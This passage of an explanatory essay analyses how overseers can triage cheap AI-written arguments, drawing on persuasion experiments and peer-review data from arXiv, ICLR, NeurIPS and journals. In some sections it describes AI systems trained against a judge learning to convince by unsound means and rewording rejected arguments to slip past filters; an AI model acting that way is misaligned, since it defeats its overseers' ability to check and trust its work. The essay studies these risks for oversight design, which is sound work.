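# Choosing which AI-generated arguments to read when persuasive text is nearly free

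## What changes when persuasive arguments cost almost nothing to make?

Triage means deciding which items get scarce attention before examining any of them fully. The word comes from medicine, but editors, courts and grant committees also do it every day, because they receive more submissions than they have time to read. The labour of writing used to limit how many arrived, since a research paper took months and a legal brief took days. With large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, producing text that looks the same takes minutes and costs little, but checking whether it is right can still take an expert hours.

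In AI safety, an AI system often makes the argument, and the question is whether to trust its work. Take a bank whose AI systems rewrite the software that moves its customers' money. Every morning they submit 400 changes, each with a written case that the change is safe, and one engineer has time to study ten. She is doing triage when she picks those ten by their titles. She is also the overseer, the person or institution responsible for judging what an AI system says or does. The judge is whoever gives the verdict on an argument. This can be the engineer herself or a smaller AI model that the bank trusts to rule in her place.

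Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. For example, a second model could look for bugs in a code change, and an engineer would check only the places it flags. In debate, another such method, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. One might argue that the change is safe and the other that it will lose payments, and the engineer, as judge, would decide after reading both. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. In that case, the engineer would read only the argument that the change is safe.

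She can make two kinds of error. False rejection is discarding a sound argument or paper, meaning one whose conclusion is true and whose reasoning supports it, as when she throws out a repair that would have worked. False acceptance is passing or endorsing an unsound one, as when she approves a change that pays some customers twice. How often she makes each error depends partly on her skill and partly on the base rate, which is the share of sound items among everything submitted. If 380 of the morning's 400 changes are safe, the base rate is 95%.

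### The size of the flood

Scientific publishing has the best counts because it records submissions. arXiv is a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before journal review, and volunteer moderators screen them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. arXiv capped submissions per author on 1 October, but that month set another record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

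A flood of low-quality papers burdens people who submit good papers as well as moderators, even when nobody rejects a good paper by mistake. In a statement reported by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. He added that people with good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

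Conference submissions have followed the same pattern. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for machine-learning research, received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026, a rise of 68%, while its pool of reviewers grew by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674 (ICLR, 2026).

The submission totals in circulation for ICLR 2027 are unofficial. Hiemstra (2026) put the number at 60,000 in a social media post, but the latest figure in the attached screenshot was 55,972. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* for its statement that submissions looked set to exceed 60,000. The number of papers that reached reviewers is firmer. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) counts 40,458 papers with public ratings in early November, against 18,791 the year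 before. That count omits papers already withdrawn and presumably also those the organisers cut before review. The organisers cut enough papers that angry authors spoke of a "guillotine", according to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026). Whichever of the unofficial totals is right, submissions nearly tripled in a year.

Submissions have also grown at other venues, though by different amounts. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, went from 9,122 submissions in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people to cope (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

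Assuming three hours per review, Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that reviewing for the first round of ICLR 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November. For NeurIPS 2026, they assumed two hours per review and estimated 92 years, three quarters of which went to papers that the conference rejected.

How much of the growth AI caused is less clear than headlines suggest. ICLR's organisers, explaining their submission rules for 2027, wrote that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could do a substantive part of the work. They said AI has since lowered the barrier to entry by making "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot understand or verify the main claims. Boboris likewise said AI tools were helping to increase arXiv's numbers. But nobody has cleanly separated AI's effect from the growth of the field, and Arbuzov and colleagues said their ICLR data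 include no test of it. For an overseer, the cause matters less than the amount there is to read per person able to read it, which is rising quickly.

Outside science, courts, lawmakers and newspapers are also struggling with a surge of AI-written filings, comments and letters because they had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how many they received, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*.

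### How persuasive machine-written argument is

Large numbers of bad arguments would be little more than a nuisance if readers could spot them at a glance. Whether readers can do so depends on how convincing machine-written arguments are, which several large experiments have measured.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue, from a pool of 707, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. They wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive. Size and personal tailoring turned out to matter less than many people had feared. Post-training, which here means further training of an existing model with persuasion as the target, raised the persuasive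 effect by as much as 51%. Instructions in the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do, raised it by as much as 27%. (Both are relative gains over the same kind of model without the treatment. They do not mean that half the participants changed their minds.)

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The methods that made the models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to use more information, and where those methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. This is a problem for triage, because a hurried reader takes specific, densely supported claims as a sign that the author has done the work. Training for persuasion seems to produce more claims that look this way, with less work behind them.

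An earlier experiment suggests that tailoring matters more. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is far larger, so its finding that tailoring is a minor factor probably deserves more weight, though the set-ups differ enough that both results could be right.

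Opinions on policy have no answer key, so neither experiment measures how often people end up believing something false. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) comes closer to the overseer's situation. Participants took a quiz while a persuader, either a person with money at stake or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in conversation for a correct or an incorrect answer. They had only the argument to go on. The model persuaded them more often than the paid humans did in both directions, raising their scores when it argued for correct answers and lowering them when it argued for incorrect ones.

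All these experiments used models much weaker than current ones, so the results probably understate how persuasive AI can now be. But the experiments also tested members of the public rather than expert reviewers, and used conversation rather than a written case that a reader can put down and check, so the results probably overstate the effect on a careful specialist. It would be a mistake to apply these percentages directly to the bank's engineer. The experiments still show that developers can train models to be more persuasive, and that the models don't necessarily become more accurate as a result.

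### What a filter leaves behind

Most institutions that receive too many arguments to read carefully start with a quick check to filter out the obviously bad ones. The filter might be an editor's glance or a cheap AI model. Suppose a fairly good filter passes 80% of sound arguments and only 10% of unsound ones.

If 50 of 1,000 arguments are sound, and the filter passes 40 of those and 95 of the 950 unsound ones, the overseer receives 135 arguments. About 30% of these are sound, a large improvement on the 5% before filtering.

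Now suppose there are 10,000 arguments and still only 50 sound ones. The filter again passes 40 sound arguments, but it also passes 995 of the 9,950 unsound ones, so about 4% of the 1,035 that reach the overseer are sound. The filter is as accurate as before and discards the same ten sound arguments; only the base rate has changed, from 5% to 0.5%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of sound arguments that pass and *u* the share of unsound ones that pass, then the share of sound arguments among those that pass is

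*sb* / (*sb* + *u*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *u* is small too. To get back to 30% in the larger pile, the filter would have to pass fewer than 1% of unsound arguments instead of 10%, while still passing 80% of the sound ones. Filters can seldom do this, because the usual way to pass fewer unsound arguments is to be stricter with everything, which also rejects more sound ones.

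The overseer's limited time makes matters worse. Suppose she can read 135 arguments, which was everything that passed in the first case. In the second case, 1,035 pass, and if she picks 135 at random, she will find about five of the 40 sound ones. The other 35 passed the filter but went unread. The result is the same as rejection for their authors and for anyone who needed what they contained.

The example makes the pessimistic assumption that all the added arguments are unsound, but AI also helps people write sound ones. If sound arguments had grown tenfold as well, the base rate would have stayed at 5% and 30% of the arguments that passed would still be sound. The overseer would still be worse off, because she would have 1,350 arguments to read instead of 135.

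Arbuzov and colleagues found that between the 2023 and 2025 editions of ICLR, the number of reviewed papers grew by a factor of 2.4, while the number with an average rating of at least 6, just above the acceptance threshold, grew by only about half. Their share fell from 21% to 13%. This looks like a falling base rate, somewhere between the two imagined cases, but the ratings alone cannot rule out that reviewers simply became more reluctant to give high marks. These years also came before the jump of 2027.

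### What being convinced is worth

Suppose an argument has passed the filter, and the judge reads it with care and finds it convincing. How much should that count?

It depends on how often unsound arguments convince her too. Say sound arguments convince her 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. Then she is three times as likely to be convinced by a sound argument as by an unsound one. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and multiplying her original odds that the argument is sound by it gives her new odds. If she started out thinking the argument was as likely to be sound as not, she should now put the odds at 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that it is sound.

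If unsound arguments become persuasive enough to convince her 80% of the time, the ratio drops to 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. Being convinced then raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to only 53%. She spends the same hours reading and feels just as sure as before, but learns almost nothing.

Even if every sound argument convinced her, the ratio would be only 100 to 80, or 1.25. The ratio can never exceed one divided by the rate at which unsound arguments convince her, so an overseer most needs to know that rate. It is also harder to learn from experience than the rate for sound arguments, because she can't tell an unsound argument that convinced her from a sound one.

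The table shows the share of sound arguments among those that pass the filter and then convince a judge who has time to read everything that passed.

| Sound arguments submitted | Unsound ones convince 30% of the time | Unsound ones convince 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 in 1,000 | 56% | 32% |
| 50 in 10,000 | 11% | 4% |

In the top left corner, an argument that survives both checks is somewhat more likely to be sound than not. In the bottom right, the judge's careful reading raises the chance that an argument is sound from 3.9% to 4.3%. Easily produced persuasive writing increases the number of arguments and makes the flaws in each one harder to spot, and these two problems compound.

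Even the table is optimistic, because it assumes that the filter and the judge make unrelated mistakes. If polished writing helps an unsound argument both pass the filter and convince the judge, then the unsound arguments that reach her are the ones most likely to fool her, and her verdict is even less reliable. But the judge can also rerun a calculation, look up a reference or ask an opponent to identify the weakest step, and a false claim often fails such checks however well it is written. Much of the research on scalable oversight looks for checks that still take little effort as arguments get better.

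### Peer review as a comparison

Scientific peer review, in which experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is the closest thing to a long-running trial of this problem. ICLR's organisers listed the first purpose of reviewing as separating signal from noise in a volume of research that no individual could read. They also noted that correctness, though mostly objective, can take a huge amount of work to verify. Someone overseeing AI systems could describe their job the same way. Editors have triaged papers under these conditions for decades, and some of the resulting data is available to study. Some conferences have sent the same papers to two separate committees, and ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects.

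The comparison is imperfect even before AI is involved. Reviewers judge significance as well as correctness, and significance is a matter of taste. Nobody observes a paper's true quality either, so studies of peer review use substitutes. Arbuzov and colleagues, for instance, define quality as what the judgments of a paper's reviewers have in common, so a prejudice the reviewers shared would count as part of the paper's quality. Experiments on AI debate can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers.

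The main difference is that a developer can train an AI author against the judge. Scientists also write to please reviewers, but they get few verdicts a year, from reviewers who change and whom they don't know, and their names are on the work. In the simplest version, the AI system produces many arguments, the judge or a model imitating the judge scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the score measures how convincing an argument is, the system learns to convince, by sound reasoning where that is easiest and by other means where it is not. In terms of the second calculation, this can raise the rate at which unsound arguments convince the judge, even if no one intends to deceive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made models more persuasive, which suggests that the risk is more than theoretical.

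An overseer also has powers that an editor lacks. She can make the AI system answer the same question a hundred times, demand the argument in small pieces, have a second system attack it, or change what the training rewards. Those powers may matter more than the disadvantage, but ordinary peer review doesn't include them, so its record can't show how well they work. The same filter would probably have a higher error rate on a system that had trained against it than researchers measured on human authors.

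## How often does a quick editorial rejection discard good work?

Selective journals usually examine a manuscript in two stages. First an editor, often alone, looks it over and decides whether to send it out for peer review. A rejection at this first stage is called a desk rejection. It is the closest thing in science to an overseer discarding an argument after a skim.

Editors at this stage are mainly deciding whether a paper belongs in their journal. *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014), written by the executive editor of *The BMJ*, a medical journal, distinguishes two judgements that authors tend to confuse. Specialists have to judge whether the authors did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions, while editors judge whether the work is interesting, important and suited to their readers. A journal for practising doctors can therefore reject a sound laboratory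 study without anyone having made a mistake.

Journals differ widely in how often they desk-reject submissions. In 2014, *International Studies Quarterly* desk-rejected 46% of its submissions and the *American Journal of Political Science* 21%, although both accepted between 8% and 10%, according to *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* Editors at *Obstetrics & Gynecology* proposed desk rejection for 20% of the manuscripts that arrived between March 2013 and December 2015, according to *Editorial Rejections in Obstetrics & Gynecology* (Zung, Benner and Chescheir). Editors at four leading economics journals desk-rejected roughly half of the about 30,000 submissions studied in *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017).

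The *Journal of Human Resources*, another selective economics journal, desk-rejected 2,365 papers between 2013 and 2018, rejected 1,018 after review and accepted 223, according to Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*. That makes 66% at the desk. (Their text puts the share at "roughly a third", but the counts also yield the 6% acceptance rate that they give, so the counts are probably right.)

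A strict editor saves reviewers a great deal of work, but also discards some good papers unless reviewers would have rejected every paper the editor turns away.

### Would another editor have agreed?

In *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?* (2019), Primack, Descoteaux and colleagues describe a direct test at *Biological Conservation*. In 2018, ten of the journal's editors each judged the same 40 manuscripts the journal had handled in 2017, without knowing which 20 had been desk-rejected and which 20 had been sent to reviewers.

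On average, 70% of the ten editors agreed with an earlier desk rejection, while the other 30% would have given the paper a full review. When the earlier decision was to send a paper out, an average of 67% agreed. At least seven of the ten agreed with one another on 29 of the 40 papers. Coin tosses would have produced that much agreement on about 14, so the decisions were far from arbitrary. The editor-in-chief had removed papers that were out of scope or plainly weak before the 2017 decisions, so these 40 came from the submissions that were harder to judge. Agreement across all submissions would presumably be higher.

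At *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, a member of the editorial board checks every proposed desk rejection and can send the paper to reviewers instead. That happened to 43 of the 1,116 manuscripts, or 4%, and the journal eventually published four of them. Reviewers wrote 85 reviews of the 43 manuscripts, about 21 for each one published, while Zung and colleagues estimate that desk rejection saved 2,825 reviews.

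The journal can't know that it made only four mistakes in 1,116, because it never sent a sample of the other 1,073 to reviewers for comparison. The board member also knew what the editor had proposed, and Zung and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged agreement. At *Biological Conservation*, editors who did not know the earlier decision disagreed with it about 30% of the time. Much of the gap between that and the 4% at *Obstetrics & Gynecology* could come from the difference in papers, since *Obstetrics & Gynecology* proposed desk rejection for only a fifth of its submissions, probably the clearest cases. But some of it probably comes from knowing the first decision. An overseer who wants someone to check what she has discarded would learn more if she hid her decision from them.

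### What became of the rejected papers

To find out whether a rejection was a mistake, researchers usually trace where the paper was eventually published and count its citations. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero did this for 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three elite medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), editors desk-rejected 722 of them. The other 286 went to reviewers, and the journals accepted 62. Of the 946 rejected manuscripts, 757 were later published elsewhere.

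On average, editors and reviewers ranked the papers sensibly. The 62 accepted papers drew more citations than the 757 published elsewhere, and among the rejected papers, those sent to reviewers drew more than those rejected at the desk. But the three journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, roughly the top 2%, as PNAS's *In This Issue* (2015) notes in its summary of the study. Editors turned down 12 of the 14 without review.

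Siler and colleagues suggested that the journals had trouble with exceptional or unconventional work. That may be true, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. The 62 accepted papers were only 8% of those eventually published, so 14 published papers drawn at random would have had about a one in three chance of including none of them. Editors desk-rejected 72% of all submissions, so about ten of any 14 would have been desk-rejected, and the actual number was 12. The data therefore don't show that editors singled out the best papers for rejection. They also show no sign that editors recognised those papers, even though the editors' judgement was good on average and publication in a famous journal should have helped the accepted papers collect citations.

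A much larger study is more favorable to editors. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors who had published in 146 ecology journals where they had previously submitted their papers, and obtained 10,580 usable histories. They called a manuscript high-impact if it later drew more citations than 90% of the papers that the journal judging it published that year. At the average journal, editors were 23% as likely to desk-reject a high-impact manuscript as an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review. By this measure, editors were better at sparing high-impact papers at the desk than after full review.

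Part of that result comes from the measure itself. Researchers cite papers in prominent journals more, partly because of where the papers appear. In the ecology study, 78% of resubmitted papers went to a journal with a lower impact factor, a score based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Rejection therefore made it harder for a paper to qualify as high-impact later, which makes the editors look more discerning than they were. The same bias affects Paine and Fox's finding that, among rejected papers that moved to a journal with a lower impact factor, only 3.8% overtook in citations the median paper of the journal that had rejected them.

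They also report that 9.2% of rejected manuscripts became high-impact papers in the journals that finally published them, and they count this as a low error rate. But by definition, about 10% of any journal's papers are in its top tenth. So 9.2% is roughly what one would expect if rejected papers ended up in journals that matched their quality, and it is weak evidence either way about mistakes.

The medical and ecology results can both be right. Ecology editors were trying to spot the top tenth of papers, mostly at journals that rejected few, whereas the medical finding concerns the top fiftieth at journals that accepted 6%. An editor could be quite good at the first task and have almost no skill at the second.

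Authors can also improve a paper between its rejection and its publication, so its later success doesn't prove that the editor misjudged the version they rejected. This bias is in the opposite direction and makes editors look worse.

Papers that are never published are harder to account for. In the medical study, 189 rejected manuscripts did not turn up in another journal, and Paine and Fox surveyed only authors who had eventually published. They argue that the missing papers are probably the worst ones, so including them would make editors look better. Many probably are, but the data can't distinguish them from good papers whose authors gave up after a discouraging rejection. Those are the most complete false rejections, because nobody ever benefits from the work.

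Card and DellaVigna avoided much of this problem because Google Scholar also records citations to unpublished papers. Papers that editors sent to reviewers and then rejected drew about 80% more citations on average than desk-rejected papers. The journal published neither group, so its prestige can't explain the difference, although reviewers' comments may have helped authors improve the reviewed papers. This is probably the cleanest evidence that editors learn something real about a paper from a quick look.

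Card and DellaVigna also found a systematic exception. Desk-rejected papers by authors with many recent publications drew more citations than reviewed papers by authors with none. To check whether well-known authors collect more citations than their papers deserve, Card and DellaVigna asked economists to compare pairs of published papers and say how many citations each should have relative to the other. The economists' answers put the better-known authors' relative citations only 2% below the actual level, with a standard error of 5%. It therefore seems more likely that editors held established authors to a higher standard, and so rejected papers that would have been more influential than some they sent to reviewers.

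### A sign of weakness that does not depend on citations

An overseer wants to know whether an argument is sound, and a famous paper can be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to measuring soundness by studying whether too many results were barely statistically significant. Economists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, or sometimes 10%. When suspiciously many results barely pass such a threshold, some authors have probably adjusted their analyses until their results passed, or left out results that did not.

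Brodeur and colleagues collected 20,206 test statistics, the numbers from which economists calculate significance, from papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*. The journal had desk-rejected 171 of the papers, rejected 210 after review and accepted 162. Results in the desk-rejected papers bunched more heavily at the thresholds for statistical significance than those in papers that went to reviewers. Editors were therefore removing a disproportionate share of the doubtful results, whether or not they were looking for them. Reviewers, by contrast, gave more favourable recommendations to papers with significant results. Together, these two tendencies left the distribution of results about the same at the end of the process as at the start.

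The study can't show what the editors were reacting to. Papers with bunched results may also have had other, more visible weaknesses, and the authors' characteristics explain part of the pattern. But the study does suggest that reading for longer doesn't always make a judge harder to fool, because the specialists who studied the papers closely were the ones who favoured striking results.

### How much better is a full review?

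A quick rejection is a mistake worth worrying about only if a longer review would have led to a different decision. NeurIPS has twice measured how often two full reviews of the same paper disagree. In 2014, its programme chairs had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions, and they analysed the results again seven years later (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers, without telling the reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, though in 2021 the organisers could still reject one with a fatal flaw.

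| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had started again with new reviewers. Many of the disagreements between the two committees were mild. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers who ran the committees about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In more serious cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had accepted them. On 24 papers, each committee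 was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

Some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising, although the organisers had asked them to treat the two separately. This may have distorted the 2021 figures somewhat.

The committees agreed least about which papers deserved a talk or other special attention. One recommended 29 papers and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That was only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% better for ordinary acceptance decisions. Choosing papers for talks involves more taste than judging whether a proof is correct, so an overseer might do better. But the committees picked about 3% of the papers, and the bank's engineer is about as selective, reading ten changes out of 400, or 2.5%. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference more selective would make its choices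 more arbitrary.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewing had been "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

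That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The accepted papers all had high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores hardly vary. The correlation among the rejected papers was also low, at 0.22, and 584 of those papers could not be found.

Later work on ICLR suggests something similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public reviews that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of the conference's papers between 2017 and 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the 2027 conference using only first-round scores. In their model, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a one in four chance of rejection, up from one in eight in 2023. The weakest papers were still usually rejected, and the median rejected paper was better than only 38% of the pool.

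Some of the good work that editors reject at the desk would have failed a full review too, so the harm done by skimming is only the extra good work it discards. For the rare outstanding paper, that extra loss may be small because careful readers are also bad at recognising such papers.

### When there is no other journal

For science as a whole, a false rejection often only delays a paper's publication. The rejected papers in the ecology study went to an average of 2.4 journals and took 478 days to reach print. About 60% of the papers that the *Journal of Human Resources* rejected eventually appeared elsewhere.

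If a good paper has a 30% chance of rejection at each journal, and the journals decide independently, the chance that three journals all reject it is under 3%. A single overseer who has the same error rate and never looks again loses 30% of the good arguments. Editors can tolerate a higher rate of false rejection than she can, because other editors correct many of their mistakes.

The arithmetic depends on the journals making different mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both accepted the papers with the most references. They argued that since some errors are inevitable, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that reviewers don't reject the same type of paper every time. If an overseer uses one AI model as a first filter to score every argument, the model will undervalue the same qualities each time, and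 sending a rejected argument to another copy of the model would correct very little.

Discarding good work matters more when some submissions are much more valuable than others. If the bank's engineer discards one of the 380 safe changes, the AI system can propose another tomorrow, so a filter that does well on average is good enough. But one of the morning's submissions might look unlike the rest and argue that a payment routine everyone trusts has been losing money for months. Discarding it could cost the bank more than all her other mistakes that week. A filter could discard every submission of this kind and still do very well on average, because they are so rare.

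Letting the AI system appeal as often as it likes would not solve the problem. Journals are slow and authors have reputations to protect, which limits how often anyone resubmits a bad paper, but an AI system can reword an unsound argument in seconds. If the filter passes 10% of unsound arguments and judges each new version afresh, an unsound argument submitted ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. It is safer for the overseer to choose which rejected arguments get a second hearing, for instance at random, so that repeated appeals give the AI system no advantage.

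## What happens to reviewers' judgement as the queue grows?

The calculations so far have used a fixed error rate for the reader, whether she has ten arguments to read or a thousand. But her error rate might rise as the queue grows. Editors call this "reviewer fatigue", a phrase they use when people decline to review, review with less care, or judge worse towards the end of a long session. There is good evidence that scholars now decline more often, mixed evidence that they take less care, and surprisingly weak evidence that they judge worse as a session goes on.

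### Declining to review

Silverchair, which owns the manuscript system ScholarOne, published a report in 2026 based on eight years of the system's records. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for every review they get, up from 2.3 in 2018 (Saver, *Future of peer review*). Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled (NISO, *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review*, 2026).

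If invitations doubled while the acceptance rate halved, the total number of reviews that scholars agreed to do seems to have stayed about the same, even though the pool of reviewers grew by 54%. For every 100 invitations, editors also wait a combined 407 days for people who refuse or never answer.

Reviewers were becoming harder to recruit at some journals long before language models could write papers, but older studies disagree about how general the problem is. *Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals* found that the share of invitations that produced a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015 at four ecology journals, but did not decline at two others, *Evolution* and *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*. *Is it becoming harder to secure reviewers for peer review?* (Albert, Gow and colleagues, 2016) found no decline at *Molecular Ecology* between 2009 and 2015. Despite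 its title, *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers* reports no trend in the number of invitations per submission between 2014 and 2021.

Scholars often decline because the editor asked the wrong person. In a 2018 survey by Publons, a service that records scholars' reviewing, 71% of respondents said they had declined papers outside their expertise, according to Santhakumar (2026), in *Peer Review Capacity Starts With the Match*. More than 40% cited lack of time, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*. This can feed on itself, since an editor who expects refusals sends more invitations to people she knows less well, and they have more reason to refuse. Silverchair found that the methods editors rely on most for finding reviewers work worst, and that an existing relationship with the reviewer works best. (It sells services to publishers,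 and it acknowledges that vendors can benefit from talk of a crisis.)

Those who accept review requests also share the work unevenly. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) asked researchers in that field how many papers they had reviewed in the past year. The most common answer for conferences was 13 to 24 (38 people), but 14 people had reviewed more than 36. A field that depends on a few very willing reviewers can lose a lot of reviewing capacity when some of them stop.

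Some journals have rejected papers within their scope because they couldn't find anyone to review them, according to Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot*. Australian researchers who surveyed 139 editors and interviewed 27 heard of editors sending 30 or more invitations to find two reviewers, according to Bizz Buzz's *Peer review is failing and science pays the price* (2026).

In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (1 December 2026), the computational biologist Turner reproduced a letter from an unnamed journal that had rejected his group's paper before any reviewer had read it. The editors wrote that submissions had risen dramatically and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months, while declining more requests than ever.

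This is one case, and an editor could use lack of capacity as a polite excuse. But if the letter was accurate, the rejection wasn't based on the paper's quality. An editor who skims papers and rejects the ones that look weak tends to remove more bad papers than good ones, but rejecting papers because no reviewers are left removes good and bad alike. The proportion of good papers among the rest therefore stays the same. The bank's engineer also selects without regard to quality when she reads changes in order of arrival and stops at six o'clock.

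### Taking less care

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can check whether reviewing got worse as the conference grew. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, counted 4,764 reviews in 2019 and 75,859 in 2026, a sixteenfold increase. The number of reviews per paper rose from three to about four in 2021 and stayed there. ICLR achieved this partly by requiring, from 2025, that every submission have an author registered as a reviewer.

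The average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, then shrank to 439 in 2026. Reviewers' stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.77 to 3.62. Nearly all of that drop came by 2023, and confidence then barely moved while the number of papers roughly quadrupled. If overload were wearing reviewers down, one would expect most of the drop to come after 2023. Gan says the figures do not test causation, because the reviewing rule and an experiment with AI feedback on reviews coincided with the growth.

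In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology. They used language models and simpler counts to measure how much each review contained, whether the paper's authors could act on it, and how closely it referred to the paper. They found no consistent decline in the median review.

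That result is only partly reassuring. A median can stay the same while the worst reviews get much worse. Kuznetsov and colleagues also left out reviews of withdrawn papers. By 2025 these papers made up a quarter of all reviewed papers at ICLR, and most were in the bottom half by score. A long, specific review can also be wrong. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used AI for reviewing tasks, and a language model can add detail and page references to a review even if the reviewer read the paper no more carefully than before.

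If reviewers were becoming careless, their scores for the same paper should vary more. Arbuzov and colleagues found that they varied slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, with the variance falling from 2.27 to 2.05. But each score became a less reliable guide to where a paper stood, because the papers had moved closer together. The estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, and ratings of 8, a clear acceptance, fell from 12.0% of all ratings to 7.8%. Reviewers may have been as careful as before, even though the papers had become harder to tell apart.

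For the 2027 conference, papers had an average of 3.09 reviews by early November, against roughly four in earlier years, though some late reviews may have arrived after that count. Reviewers also had four possible ratings instead of six. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, the share of accepted papers that really belonged in the top 32% by quality fell by 5.4 percentage points, from 63.9% in 2026 to 58.5% in 2027. Having fewer reviews accounted for 2.5 to 3.1 of those points, the coarser rating scale for 1.6 to 2.2, and noisier ratings for only 0.7. These estimates suggest that the way the organisers spread reviewers over more papers did far more harm that year than any decline in the reviewers' own judgement.

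### Judging worse late in a session

The best-known evidence that judgement deteriorates over a session comes from Israeli parole boards. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that the chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65% for the first case in a session to almost zero for the last, then returned to 65% after a food break (recounted in Glöckner, 2016, *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*).

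An effect that large made some specialists suspicious. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges at Cornell, said in Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* that the boards might have ordered their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011), interviewed people who worked with the boards and found that the order was not arbitrary. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, usually came last.

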